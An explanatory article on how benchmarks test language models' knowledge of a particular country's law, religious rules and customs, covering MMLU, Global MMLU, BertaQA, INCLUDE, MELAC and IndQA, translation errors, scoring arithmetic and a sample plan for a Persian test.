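# Testing language models on a nation's law, religious rules and customs

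## What these tests are and what they measure

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Researchers and developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed scoring. Some benchmarks cover a single country's statutes, its customs and the rules of the religions people practise there. They exist because a model can write fluently in a language but give wrong answers about the place where people speak it. *Beyond translation*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks a chatbot in Greek about local traffic regulations and gets a reply in fluent Greek based on UK law.

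### How a benchmark works

Most of these tests use multiple choice. Each question has a few options, usually four, and an answer key lists the one that counts as correct. Test writers call the wrong options distractors. A script gives the model each question and compares its choice with the key. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so a model that gets 210 out of 300 right scores 70%.

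A model that picked at random would also score something. With k options its expected accuracy is 1/k, and this is the chance level. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives 25% for a science test with four options and 20% for a common-sense test with five. Chance level changes how one should read every score above it. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction p of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

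p + (1 − p)/k

A model that scores 50% on a four-option test knows only about a third of the answers, if it guesses blindly on the rest. This estimate is rough because real models seldom guess blindly. They may rule out an implausible option and do better than chance on the questions they don't know, or fall for a tempting wrong answer and do worse.

The MMLU benchmark set the pattern for these tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 four-option questions in English, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for American examinations such as the medical licensing exam. Each prompt contains up to five solved examples followed by the new question, and the model's answer is whichever letter from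 A to D it gives the highest probability. Most versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, scored about 25%, which is chance level, while the largest reached 43.9%. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by guesswork.

MMLU became the default for fairly practical reasons. Models had reached human level on an earlier test of language understanding, SuperGLUE, about a year after its release, and MMLU left them plenty of room to improve. It also combined results from a wide range of school and professional subjects into one score. Its multiple-choice answers can be marked without judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose that format because free-text answers are notoriously hard to grade and have no standard measure. Mai and Liang (2024) wrote in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that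 MMLU scores featured prominently in the evaluation of virtually all language models. Leading models now exceed 90%, according to VIPS's *MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding)*, a college glossary entry, so little of that room to improve remains.

A model's benchmark score depends partly on how the test is run. Mai and Liang ran 25 models through MMLU with standardised prompts and compared the results with the developers' published figures. Many were close, but Claude 2.1 scored 73.5%, against a published 78.5%. They also noted that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with the ordinary one. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little unless the same people tested both in the same way.

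### Law, religious rules and custom

A culture-specific question requires knowledge of a particular country, region or community, while a culture-agnostic question, such as one in arithmetic, does not. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, made nearly the same distinction among MMLU questions. At least three people read each question in a sample and marked whether a correct answer depended on cultural knowledge, geographic knowledge or a dialect of English. If half or more of the readers marked the same one of these, the question counted as culturally sensitive.

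The wording of a question does not always show which country's law it tests. In one MMLU law question, a door-to-door salesman ignores a "no trespassing" sign, drives up to a house and is injured by an explosive charge that the owner has buried in the driveway. Whether he can recover damages depends on which country's law applies, but the question does not name a country.

National law consists of the statutes, regulations and court decisions that a state makes and enforces. A short test question could be "Does an Australian citizen need a visa to visit Chile?" In March 2025, the correct answer was yes. OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that ChatGPT told Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, that he didn't need one, and that he missed his conference as a result. A person from elsewhere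 could easily make the same mistake by guessing from the rules for similar countries, since Chile let American and British tourists in without a visa at the time.

Religious rules are what a faith requires, permits or forbids, whether or not the state is involved. In Islam, they can differ between schools of law (madhabs), the recognised traditions of jurisprudence. For example, the Ja'fari school, which most Iranians follow, allows a healthy Muslim who is at home to say the noon and afternoon prayers one right after the other. The Hanafi school, which predominates in Turkey and much of South and Central Asia, requires each prayer to be said at its own time. A test question about this must name the school to have a single correct answer. Otherwise, a devout Muslim from Istanbul could answer from a lifetime of practice and still be marked wrong on an Iranian test.

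Customs and social knowledge cover what people in a place expect of one another without any authority having made it a rule. For example, a passenger in Tehran asks the taxi driver what she owes, and he says she owes nothing. She should offer again and pay, because his refusal is part of *taarof*, the Iranian code of ritual politeness, and both of them know the fare is due. A visitor who took the driver literally would leave without paying.

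These categories overlap. Much of Iranian family law comes from Shi'a jurisprudence, so a question about inheritance could be classed as law or religion. The legal and religious answers might differ if parliament has amended the rule.

### Knowing a rule and holding a value

The sample questions above are all about what the rule is, not whether it is a good one. Other tests measure attitudes, and newspaper articles about "cultural bias" in AI tend to confuse the two kinds of test.

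*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, the standard example of an attitude test. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Researchers measure how closely a model's answers resemble those of real respondents in each country, rather than scoring them against an answer key.

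A test can ask about divorce as a matter of law or of values. A legal question might ask on what grounds a wife in Iran may petition a court for divorce, and a model should answer it correctly every time. The World Values Survey instead has people rate how far divorce can be justified. If 60% of a country's respondents lean one way and 40% the other, a model that always gives the majority's view misrepresents the population. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) draws a similar distinction between concrete cultural objects and abstract ones, such as values and opinions. For the abstract kind, it places the model on a map of national survey averages and measures the straight-line distance to each country. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) adds a reason for keeping values separate from facts: values guide and justify behaviour, so they may carry over to new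 situations in a way that facts do not.

A model's score on a test of legal knowledge is poor evidence of how it will score on a test of attitudes, and vice versa. A model can state Iranian divorce law correctly but answer every attitude question more like Swedes than Iranians, or get the law wrong but answer the attitude questions like Iranians.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) also describes several problems with attitude tests. Models forced to choose an option can give different answers from those they give in free text, and small changes to the prompt can shift the choice. Each scale in the Values Survey Module, a popular questionnaire, includes a constant that the researcher picks, so the distance between a model's score and a country's published score has no definite value. A question on visa rules avoids this scoring problem because its answer exists outside the test, but the MMLU comparisons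 by Mai and Liang suggest that answers to such questions are still sensitive to changes in the prompt.

The distinction is harder to hold for customs, because the "correct" answer about a custom is itself a fact about what many people think. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The average rating in a society serves as its norm. A model that estimates the Iranian average correctly has shown knowledge of Iranian attitudes, but it need not share them. The paper's finding that models understate how much norms differ between societies is therefore about their knowledge of people's opinions. The averages are only as good as the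 sample behind them. About 70% of the respondents were students, with a mean age of 28, and a typical average was based on some 54 ratings.

### From translated tests to local ones

For the first few years after 2020, testing a model in another language mostly meant running an English benchmark through machine translation. Singh and colleagues cite versions of MMLU made this way in 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's. Translation was cheap and kept scores comparable across languages, but the translated tests still asked about American law. Researchers then turned to examinations that countries already set for their own citizens. The largest such collection, INCLUDE, built by EPFL with the company Cohere and partners in many countries, draws on more than 197,000 questions in 44 languages, all in their original wording, from sources ranging from school papers to marine licensing tests. Exams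 are a rich source of questions on law and medicine, but they don't cover everyday customs such as how to pay a taxi driver. Somebody has to write those questions from scratch, and from 2025 local experts did so more often. Lawyers and clergymen, for example, wrote the Iranian law and religion questions for the benchmark published in *MELAC* (Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues, 2025). These stages overlap a good deal. *MELAC* lists culturally adapted sets for Arabic and Korean from 2024, and a Persian exam collection of 20,192 questions from the same year.

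### Who uses the tests, and why errors matter

Some of the largest model developers have already adopted INCLUDE, according to EPFL. Organisations that want to offer a chatbot to a particular audience are also likely to use these tests. Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026) reports that Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's biggest Islamic organisations, has launched its own AI service for questions about worship, daily life and fatwas (religious rulings). Such an organisation needs to know whether a model gives the organisation's own rulings or someone else's, which MMLU does not measure.

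A wrong answer can cause concrete harm. In *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co*, a decision of Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, the applicant had attached an extract of advice from ChatGPT. The advice was that the company had breached various employment and other statutory obligations and that he should start several legal actions. The tribunal could see no basis for this advice and described the resulting case as hopeless. Its decision puts on official record that the advice on Australian law was wrong. The advice also included a recommendation to consult a lawyer or a union representative first, which Deysel did not do, so he was partly at fault. The Commission has since introduced mandatory requirements for anyone who uses AI to prepare an application, in force from 20 October 2026 (Park, 2026, *Australia's Fair Work Commission introduces guidance on use of generative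 artificial intelligence*).

A more serious allegation is now before a court in San Francisco. Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Dane, says that ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that Danish tenancy law let him withhold rent without losing his home, and that he was evicted in June 2026. Thorsen (2026), in *Danish man is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction*, stresses that nobody has proved this. Bad legal information is only part of the complaint, which also describes more than 41,000 messages and a supposed business worth billions.

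Cases like these show that errors happen and can do harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often errors happen. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London tenant who used AI to prepare his challenge to a rent increase under English law, after which the tribunal cut his rent by about $279 a month. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 suspected or confirmed British cases of legal citations that AI invented, but there is no matching count of filings in which AI got the citations right. A benchmark tests every model on the same questions and records both right and wrong answers, so it gives an error rate, at least for those questions.

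## What general and translated benchmarks leave out

A benchmark's total score does not show how many of its questions concern a particular country. Anyone who has the questions can find out by labeling each one with the knowledge needed to answer it and counting the labels. They can then score models separately on the questions that need local knowledge and on the rest.

### Labelling the questions

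Much depends on the labellers' instructions. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which tested 79 models in native languages and in English, had people mark whether a question "requires local cultural knowledge to answer correctly". They could choose yes, no or unsure, and the examples of such knowledge ranged from festivals and food to laws, institutions and religion. Under this wording, a history question that mentions France should be labelled no if it can be answered from the passage printed above it. It's easier to make the opposite mistake and choose no when a question does require local knowledge. An American labeller, for example, may not notice that the MMLU question about the explosive charge in the driveway assumes American law.

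Several people should label each question, since they will disagree. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, took 100 questions from native tests in each of five Nordic and Baltic languages and had three native speakers label each one. All three agreed on 91% of the Estonian questions but on only 65% of the Norwegian ones. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to label thousands more. It matched the human majority on 90.6% of the 500 native questions but on only 73.3% of a sample of MMLU questions, where it missed 38% of those that people had marked as culturally sensitive. Many of the clues there were implicit, such as inches, dollars or an American setting. A model can therefore do most of the labelling for a Danish citizenship test, but people are still needed to audit MMLU.

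### What Global MMLU found

The best-known audit of this kind is Global MMLU. Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and worked with 200 labellers, some of them paid professionals and others volunteers. They found that 792 questions, or 27.8%, needed knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. Regional knowledge alone accounted for 54.7% of these and cultural knowledge alone for 32.7%. Dialect hardly mattered. The share varies a great deal by subject:

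| Subject group | Questions sampled | Needing such knowledge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities (including law) | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medical | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |

The 28% figure comes from a sample that weights every subject equally, whereas MMLU has more than 1,500 questions on professional law and about 100 on many other subjects. The "culturally sensitive" label also covers more than questions about one country. More than 80% of the philosophy questions received it, although students in many countries may well study the same philosophers. All 50 Moral Scenarios questions were counted because their instructions refer to moral standards in the US. The share of questions that test one country's law, institutions or customs must therefore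 be lower than 28%, but the published figures don't show by how much.

There is less doubt about which places the questions concern. North America received 64.5% of the region labels and Europe 20.4%. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western, 4% South Asian, 2.7% Middle Eastern and 1.1% African. Nearly three quarters of the questions on Western culture needed knowledge of the United States. About 355 questions in the sample needed cultural knowledge, so only about ten concerned the Middle East, most of them on Iraq or Turkey, which is too few to show how well a model knows Iran.

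### Rescoring the models

Singh and colleagues then scored 14 models on each part of the sample and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking on all 2,850 questions. The culturally agnostic part produced an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, totalling 3.7 places. The culturally sensitive part produced 5.7, totalling 7.3 places, and mid-size models moved most. The team concluded that relying on translated MMLU distorts model rankings.

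That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The sensitive part is much smaller, and fewer questions give a noisier ranking whatever their subject. Thellmann and colleagues removed both problems by comparing the ranking on sensitive MMLU questions directly with the ranking on an equal number of agnostic ones, for 29 models in six languages. Agreement, measured with Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), was between 0.91 and 0.94. At 0.91, only about 18 of the 406 possible pairs of models swapped order. However, the models ranged from under one billion to 123 billion parameters, which makes most pairs easy to order. Models of similar strength, which people have the most trouble choosing between, could still change places.

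The accuracy figures can also mislead in another way. The 14 models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones, with the large open models averaging 66.8% and 61.6%. The sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well anyway, while the agnostic ones include a lot of hard science and medicine, so the gap doesn't show that the models knew cultures better than chemistry. On Global MMLU Lite, a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind, the models generally did better on the agnostic ones. *The Art of Asking* (2025) has a typical result, with one model scoring 67.7% on the agnostic questions and 60.5% on the sensitive ones. With only 200 questions in each group, a gap of that size could be due to chance in which questions were chosen. An auditor who rescores models should match the subjects and difficulty of the two groups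 as closely as possible and use several hundred questions in each.

### Why a translated law question is still about American law

Translators of benchmarks leave the answer key unchanged, so a translated question can still test the law of the country it came from. Suppose an American exam asks at what age a person may buy beer, and the keyed answer is 21. In the German translation, a model can get the mark by knowing American law and reading German, while a German who answers 16, the correct age under German law, is marked wrong. Localisation, which also replaces names, units and settings, makes the problem worse if it sets the question in a Munich shop and nobody looks up the German rule, because the keyed answer is then wrong for the question asked.

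Singh and colleagues labelled the test's original English questions and applied the same labels to the versions in 41 other languages. The Persian version therefore contains the same 792 sensitive questions as the English one, with the same handful on the Middle East. The researchers name US history, US accounting and US law as subjects that stay American in translation. In the published version of the study, they add that translated tests often examine knowledge irrelevant to speakers of the language.

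Questions first written in a language may not be about the place where it is spoken. *Gold vs. Translation* labeled 97.8% of the questions in a Swedish test of facts about Sweden as needing local knowledge, but only 14.3% of those in a collection of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, since mathematics and medicine are much the same everywhere. That 14.3% is lower than MMLU's share, so native question sets are worth auditing too.

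### Measuring the gap directly

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, June 2024) was an early demonstration of what general questions miss. It contains 4,756 trivia questions, about half on subjects of general interest and half on subjects from the Basque Country, a region across northern Spain and south-western France with its own language. One local question is about the birthplace of Julian Retegi, a champion of the ball game Basque pelota, and one global question is about who wrote the music for James Bond. Professional translators put all the questions into English from the original Basque.

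Having every question in both languages lets researchers separate knowledge from language skill. Models failed the local questions in English too, so weak Basque alone doesn't explain the failures. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models then available, scored 91.7% on the global questions in English and 72.2% on the local ones. Each question had three options, so if the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 88% of the global answers and 58% of the local ones. Across 20 models, the gap in scores averaged 26.7 points. Some of that gap might come from harder local questions, although the two sets had a similar mix of questions labelled easy, medium and hard. On the local questions in Basque, GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped only slightly, to 69.5%, while that of Llama 2 70B, an open model trained mainly on English, fell from 49.2% to 37.4%.

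Etxaniz and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 70B further trained on Basque text. In English, its score rose by 13.5 points on local questions and fell by 4.1 on global ones. A developer with only the global questions would have concluded that the Basque training did harm. This result is a stronger argument for local questions than the model rankings are, because local and global scores were strongly correlated and would have ranked the models in much the same order.

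The models of 2024 are out of date, so 72% is no guide to what current ones know about the Basque Country. Training methods have also improved. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that, in English, a newer base model scored 75.6% on the global questions and 49.1% on the local ones, while its Basque-trained counterpart scored 76.1% and 61.7%. The Basque-trained model no longer did worse on global trivia, though its MMLU score was still about four points lower than the base model's. BertaQA is now part of a public leaderboard for the languages of Spain and Latin America, described in *La Leaderboard* (2025). Contamination is a greater worry now, because the questions have been openly available since 2024, when a web search for them found nothing.

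BertaQA covers one region, but *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) extends the comparison to 31 languages, with 500 questions written separately for each. Annotators rated how local the topics of each language's 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages were, with a singer unknown outside Sweden at the local end of the scale and YouTube at the other. Native speakers wrote questions on the more local topics, other people reviewed them, and two more tried to answer each one. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the other questions into English. Models had to write a short answer rather than pick an option, so guessing added almost nothing to their scores. The best of 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged only 34.4%.

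For each language there were now two scores to compare: one on questions that local people had written, and one on English questions in translation. For some languages they were far apart. GPT-4o's differences ran from 22 points in one direction to 14 in the other, and Gemini's from 21 to 15. A developer using the translated questions would have badly misjudged some languages and might have picked the wrong ones to improve. Yet the ranking of the 11 models was the same on both kinds of question. Translated questions were good enough for choosing the best model overall, but not for finding out how well it knew a given place. (*Gold vs. Translation* examines more generally whether translated scores predict native ones, and the answer varies from test to test.)

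These differences don't measure local knowledge alone. For instance, models did surprisingly well on the Tagalog questions, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions. MultiLoKo's questions also come from popular Wikipedia pages, so they show little about whether a model knows inheritance law or the rules of prayer.

### How an average hides a gap

Averaged over the 30 languages, the difference between GPT-4o's two scores was only 0.35 points. Large errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. A general benchmark hides a gap in a slightly different way, by giving local questions very little weight. Let w be the share of local questions in a test, L a model's accuracy on them and G its accuracy on the rest. The total score is then

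wL + (1 − w)G

If 50 of a test's 1,000 questions are local, a model can get all 50 wrong and still score 91.2% by answering 912 of the other 950 (96%) correctly. With four options per question, it would probably guess 12 or 13 of the local ones correctly, raising its score to about 92.5% and making the failure slightly harder to see.

Suppose a second model does equally well on the 950 general questions and also gets 45 of the 50 local ones right, for a total of 95.7%. The two models differ by 90 points on the local questions but by only 4.5 points overall, which is less than the gap between the two MMLU scores for Claude 2.1 that Mai and Liang compared. For someone who needs advice on local law, the worse model can even have the higher total. A model that gets 98% of the general questions and none of the local ones right scores 93.1%, while one that gets 92% of the general questions and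 90% of the local ones right scores 91.9%.

In this example, a model could miss every local question and still score 95%, so only a higher total guarantees that it got any of them right. A score of 97% means 970 correct answers, of which at most 950 can be general, so at least 20 of the 50 local answers must be right. In the labelled MMLU sample, each non-Western region makes up far less than 5% of the questions. A model that missed all ten or so questions on Middle Eastern culture would lose about a third of a percentage point.

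### Missing content and translation errors

Translated benchmarks also contain translation mistakes, a separate fault that people often confuse with the lack of local content. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) reports several kinds in Ukrainian versions of MMLU. "Lifespan" had become "life cycle", which changes the question's meaning, and an aquatic organism had become a watery one. The option "Only I", where I is a Roman numeral, had become "only me". Many such errors arise because the software translates a question and its options separately. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from other languages, including a Slovenian arithmetic problem in which feet became metres and the calculation no longer worked.

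Human translation doesn't guarantee quality. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that its Hindi-speaking co-authors found the Hindi version of MMLU, which OpenAI published as professionally translated, archaic and in places ungrammatical. They compared three versions of 50 questions without knowing which was which. A new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro received 45% of the votes, an edited version of OpenAI's text 38%, and OpenAI's original 17%.

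Such errors lower scores. The study of translation errors compared eight models' answers in English with their answers in translation, using questions from MMLU and two other tests. A translation error was associated with a drop of roughly 6 to 8 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, after allowing for whether the model could solve the English original. GPT-5.2 labelled about 63% of the translated cases as containing an error, so the overall loss was around 4 points. The ranking of the models barely changed. The labels are imperfect, since GPT-5.2 and a professional translator often marked different passages as wrong, but estimates based on other automatic labels also associated errors with lower scores.

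The gain from retranslating can be smaller. When Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated MMLU with newer methods, scores rose by an average of 0.94 points across seven languages. The new translations may still contain errors, so this gain may not reflect the full effect of translation errors on scores. Errors can also raise a score. In Winogrande, a model chooses which of two nouns fills a gap. In a Ukrainian version, the ending of a verb agreed with only one of the nouns, which gave the answer away.

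Better translation fixes these errors, and language models are making it cheap. But it doesn't supply missing content. Even a perfect German translation of the beer question still tests American law. A translation error shows up when a model answers a question correctly in English but fails it in another language, though weak command of that language can have the same effect. Missing content never shows up in the scores, because the benchmark doesn't include the questions that would reveal it. An auditor finds it by counting the questions about the country, and the only way to fix it is to add more of them.

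## Choosing the scope and the source of questions

The builders of a local test first have to decide what its score will be used for, because one set of questions seldom suits every purpose. An agency choosing between two chatbots needs questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the agency wants to know whether one chatbot is good enough for the public, it needs the ordinary questions that people ask, including easy ones. A developer tracking progress over several years needs hard questions, because models would soon get nearly full marks on an easy set.

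*Inspect India Evals* (2026), a test suite from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, reflects the concerns of a government that expects people to use chatbots everywhere, including in remote villages. It combines questions on Indian culture with tests of social bias, responses to harmful prompts in Indian languages, and safety in digital public services. Two models, Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 27B, tied at 80% on its composite index. A reader who only needs to know which model is more accurate on Indian customs has to look at the separate results.

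It also helps to check which tests other people already use. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers report results on tests that overlap little, and that no Indian-language benchmark has become a common standard. Most of the results come from the developers themselves. Builders who include some questions from an existing test can at least compare their scores on those questions with someone else's.

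### Country, communities and languages

People who share a language can live under different laws, so a test's language doesn't determine its country. Argentina lets people vote at 16 and Spain at 18, so a question in Spanish about the voting age has no single answer until someone names the country. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the successor to the INCLUDE exam collection, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) therefore tell the model which country each question comes from. Their Spanish questions come from 20 countries, but their 6,143 Azerbaijani questions all come from Azerbaijan. Millions of people in Iran also speak Azerbaijani, and a model could do well on those questions without knowing any Iranian law.

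Within a country, benchmark builders have to decide whose questions to include. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) first interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work in health care about what people ask and what could go wrong. Four of the organisations already ran chatbots. The team then turned the answers into instructions for 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, who wrote questions from their own experience for 10 rupees (roughly 12 US cents) per question. This is a cheap way to find topics that researchers would miss. But the writers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly, so they probably missed some questions an elderly villager would ask.

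### A plan for 500 questions

Suppose an advice service in Iran wants a chatbot to answer the public in Persian. For each subject, it will use the test to decide whether staff must check the answers first. It could divide 500 questions like this:

| Subject | Questions | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Family and inheritance law | 50 | Lawyers |
| Housing and employment law | 50 | Lawyers, professional exams |
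| Traffic rules and official paperwork | 50 | Driving tests, lawyers |
| Ja'fari (Shi'a) rules | 80 | Clergy |
| Sunni rules, with the school of law named | 40 | Clergy |
| Zoroastrian rules | 30 | Clergy |
| Hospitality, gifts and *taarof* | 50 | Residents of several provinces |
| Weddings, mourning and festivals | 50 | Residents of several provinces |
| Shopping, travel and neighbours | 50 | Residents of several provinces |
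| Culture-agnostic questions | 50 | Localised English tests |

These proportions reflect the service's work rather than the size of each community. Fewer than one Iranian in a thousand is Zoroastrian, so a plan proportional to population would have no questions on Zoroastrian rules, and the service wouldn't find out how well its chatbot served those callers.

The number of questions on a subject limits what anyone can conclude from the score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

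1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 50%, this margin is about 4 points either way on the full 500 questions, 8 points on the 150 law questions and 18 points on the 30 Zoroastrian ones. The formula assumes the questions are a random sample of all those the test could have included, which is never quite true. The service could base a decision about law on the law score, but it would need more Zoroastrian questions to detect anything less than a severe failure.

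The 50 culture-agnostic questions are meant to identify models with weak Persian. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar split in a reduced version of its test, with at most 500 questions per language from regional subjects and 50 from science and mathematics. However, mathematics and chemistry were among the hardest subjects for GPT-4o, so a low score on such questions may have nothing to do with language. Simple questions that test reading and everyday reasoning are better for detecting weak Persian.

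The people writing questions about customs need a more detailed list of topics than the one in the table, or too many of them will write about the Persian New Year. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a test of Indian customs, is a useful model because it is almost the same size. It divides 515 questions into eight domains and 39 topics, with about 13 questions per topic. Festivals and rituals have 109 questions, relations between people have 86, and the other domains, such as clothing, food and traffic, have 47 to 59 each.

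### Where questions come from

Test builders can collect existing exams, commission experts, localise English questions or have a language model write new ones.

| Source | Cost | Authenticity | Difficulty | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing exams | Low | High, but few exams cover customs | Suited to human candidates | Models may have seen the papers in training |
| Commissioned experts | Highest | High in any subject | The writers can choose it | A few people's blind spots |
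| Localised English questions | Low to moderate | Low, since the content stays foreign | Known roughly from the English test | The answer may not fit the new setting |
| Model-written questions | Lowest | Depends on who supplies the facts | Often too easy for the model that wrote them | The model's own gaps shape the test |

### Collecting existing exams

The INCLUDE team and its partners gathered 1,926 exams from 52 countries. Software extracted the questions, options and answers from PDFs and web forms. Native speakers then compared the results with the originals, corrected mistakes and removed questions that depended on a picture or table. This gave 118,606 questions. Another 78,637, about 40% of the total, came from six published benchmarks, including the Persian exam collection from 2024.

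Exam questions are more authentic than most because the authority that sets a driving test, for example, also decides which answers are right. However, Romanou and colleagues classed 34.4% of their exam questions as needing no regional knowledge, 18.8% as concerning law, regulations or procedures, and 16.4% as cultural. The remaining 30.4%, such as questions about business practice, might depend on the region. These figures are rough because the team labelled whole exams rather than single questions.

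Exam writers set the difficulty for human candidates, and it varies by country. GPT-4o scored about 77% on the reduced version of INCLUDE. On professional certification exams, it averaged 68.6% across languages but only 43.2% in Persian. Its Persian scores in geography and sociology were over 66%. The low professional score could mean that the model had little information about Iranian professional rules, or that the Iranian exams were harder. History allowed a fairer comparison because some countries set exams on both their own history and world history. GPT-4o scored higher on world history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu.

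*INCLUDE-2.0*, published in November 2026, has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, about 78% of them new. It also improves the labelling by having GPT-5.5 classify each question separately. On a sample of 100, the model's labels matched those of two human annotators about 80% of the time on average. The best model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged 79.7% on questions in their original languages. It scored 86.4% on widely documented facts about a region but 75.2% on facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and local dishes. All the other models also scored lower on the local facts. Facts that English reference works leave out are therefore a good source of hard questions.

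Collecting exam questions is cheap. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou and colleagues offered contributors either co-authorship or a base rate of $0.50 to $0.70 per question, with small bonuses for manual extraction and for covering several subjects. At those rates, 500 questions would cost $250 to $350 before bonuses and any further checks. But the builder is limited to what the exams contain, and law makes up only about 7% of *INCLUDE-2.0* and religious studies about 3%.

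The Iranian benchmark in *MELAC* includes Expert-Eval, a collection of 49,669 exam questions. Farsi and colleagues took them from national student Olympiads, entrance exams for master's and doctoral programmes, the exam for apprentice lawyers and a competency exam for psychologists and counsellors. The exams were public, but only as uneditable PDFs and images, so a team of 30 typists copied them out and set the formulas in LaTeX. Most questions have four options and some have five.

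Farsi and colleagues acknowledge that minor transcription errors may remain despite checking. Even a 1% error rate would leave about 500 faulty questions, as many as in the whole sample plan, though it would barely change the total score. The questions are hard, and the best of the 41 models, GPT-4.1, got 59.9% right. But the subjects include engineering, mathematics and medicine as well as law, so that score doesn't measure how well a model knows Iran. The advice service would do better to use only the questions from the lawyers' exam.

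Contamination is harder to rule out with exams than with new questions. Farsi and colleagues kept their test sets private to limit contamination, but the original exam papers were already online. A model may have been trained on an exam, and possibly its answers, even if it was never trained on the typed version.

### Commissioning experts

Experts can write about any subject in the plan, including those that no exam covers. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a set of 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life, written by 261 experts, an average of about nine each. The questions span 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Their ten subject areas include law and ethics, religion and spirituality, and food. The writers included a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster, and a professor of architecture who specialises in the temples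 of Odisha in eastern India.

IndQA asks for written answers instead of offering options. For each question, an expert wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, each worth a number of points according to its importance. A criterion can require something in the answer or forbid it. Another language model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

points for the criteria met / total points available

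If a question has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets the first and third scores 70%. Blind guessing earns very little, and an incomplete answer still gets some credit. But the experts have much more to write, and other experts then review each question until everyone approves it.

If a lawyer charges $40 an hour and needs an hour for each question, a set of 500 costs $20,000. That is more than 60 times the price of collecting exam questions at the *INCLUDE-2.0* rates. A smaller project can save money by using multiple choice, the format lawyers used for *MELAC*'s questions on Iranian law.

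OpenAI also filtered the questions by trying each draft on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5). It kept a question only if most of them failed to give an acceptable answer. This left plenty of room for models to improve, but it also lowered the scores of the models used in the filter.

For example, two models, A and B, might each answer 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, with 250 questions that both get wrong. The builder keeps only the 400 questions that A failed. If A gives the same answers again, it scores zero. B fails 250 of the 400 and gets the other 150 right, so it scores 37.5%. The models had equal scores on the full set, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of questions.

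IndQA's filter is milder than this. A model could pass a question that most of the others failed, and even a poor answer can earn some points. The bias still runs in the same direction, and OpenAI warns that it may put all of the company's models at a disadvantage against those of other companies. Adda247's *IndQA*, an article from an Indian exam-preparation site, gives the launch scores:

| Model | Developer | Score | Used in the filter |
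|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 34.9% | For part of the set |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 34.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 29.7% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 28.5% | No |
| o3 | OpenAI | 28.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 20.3% | Yes |
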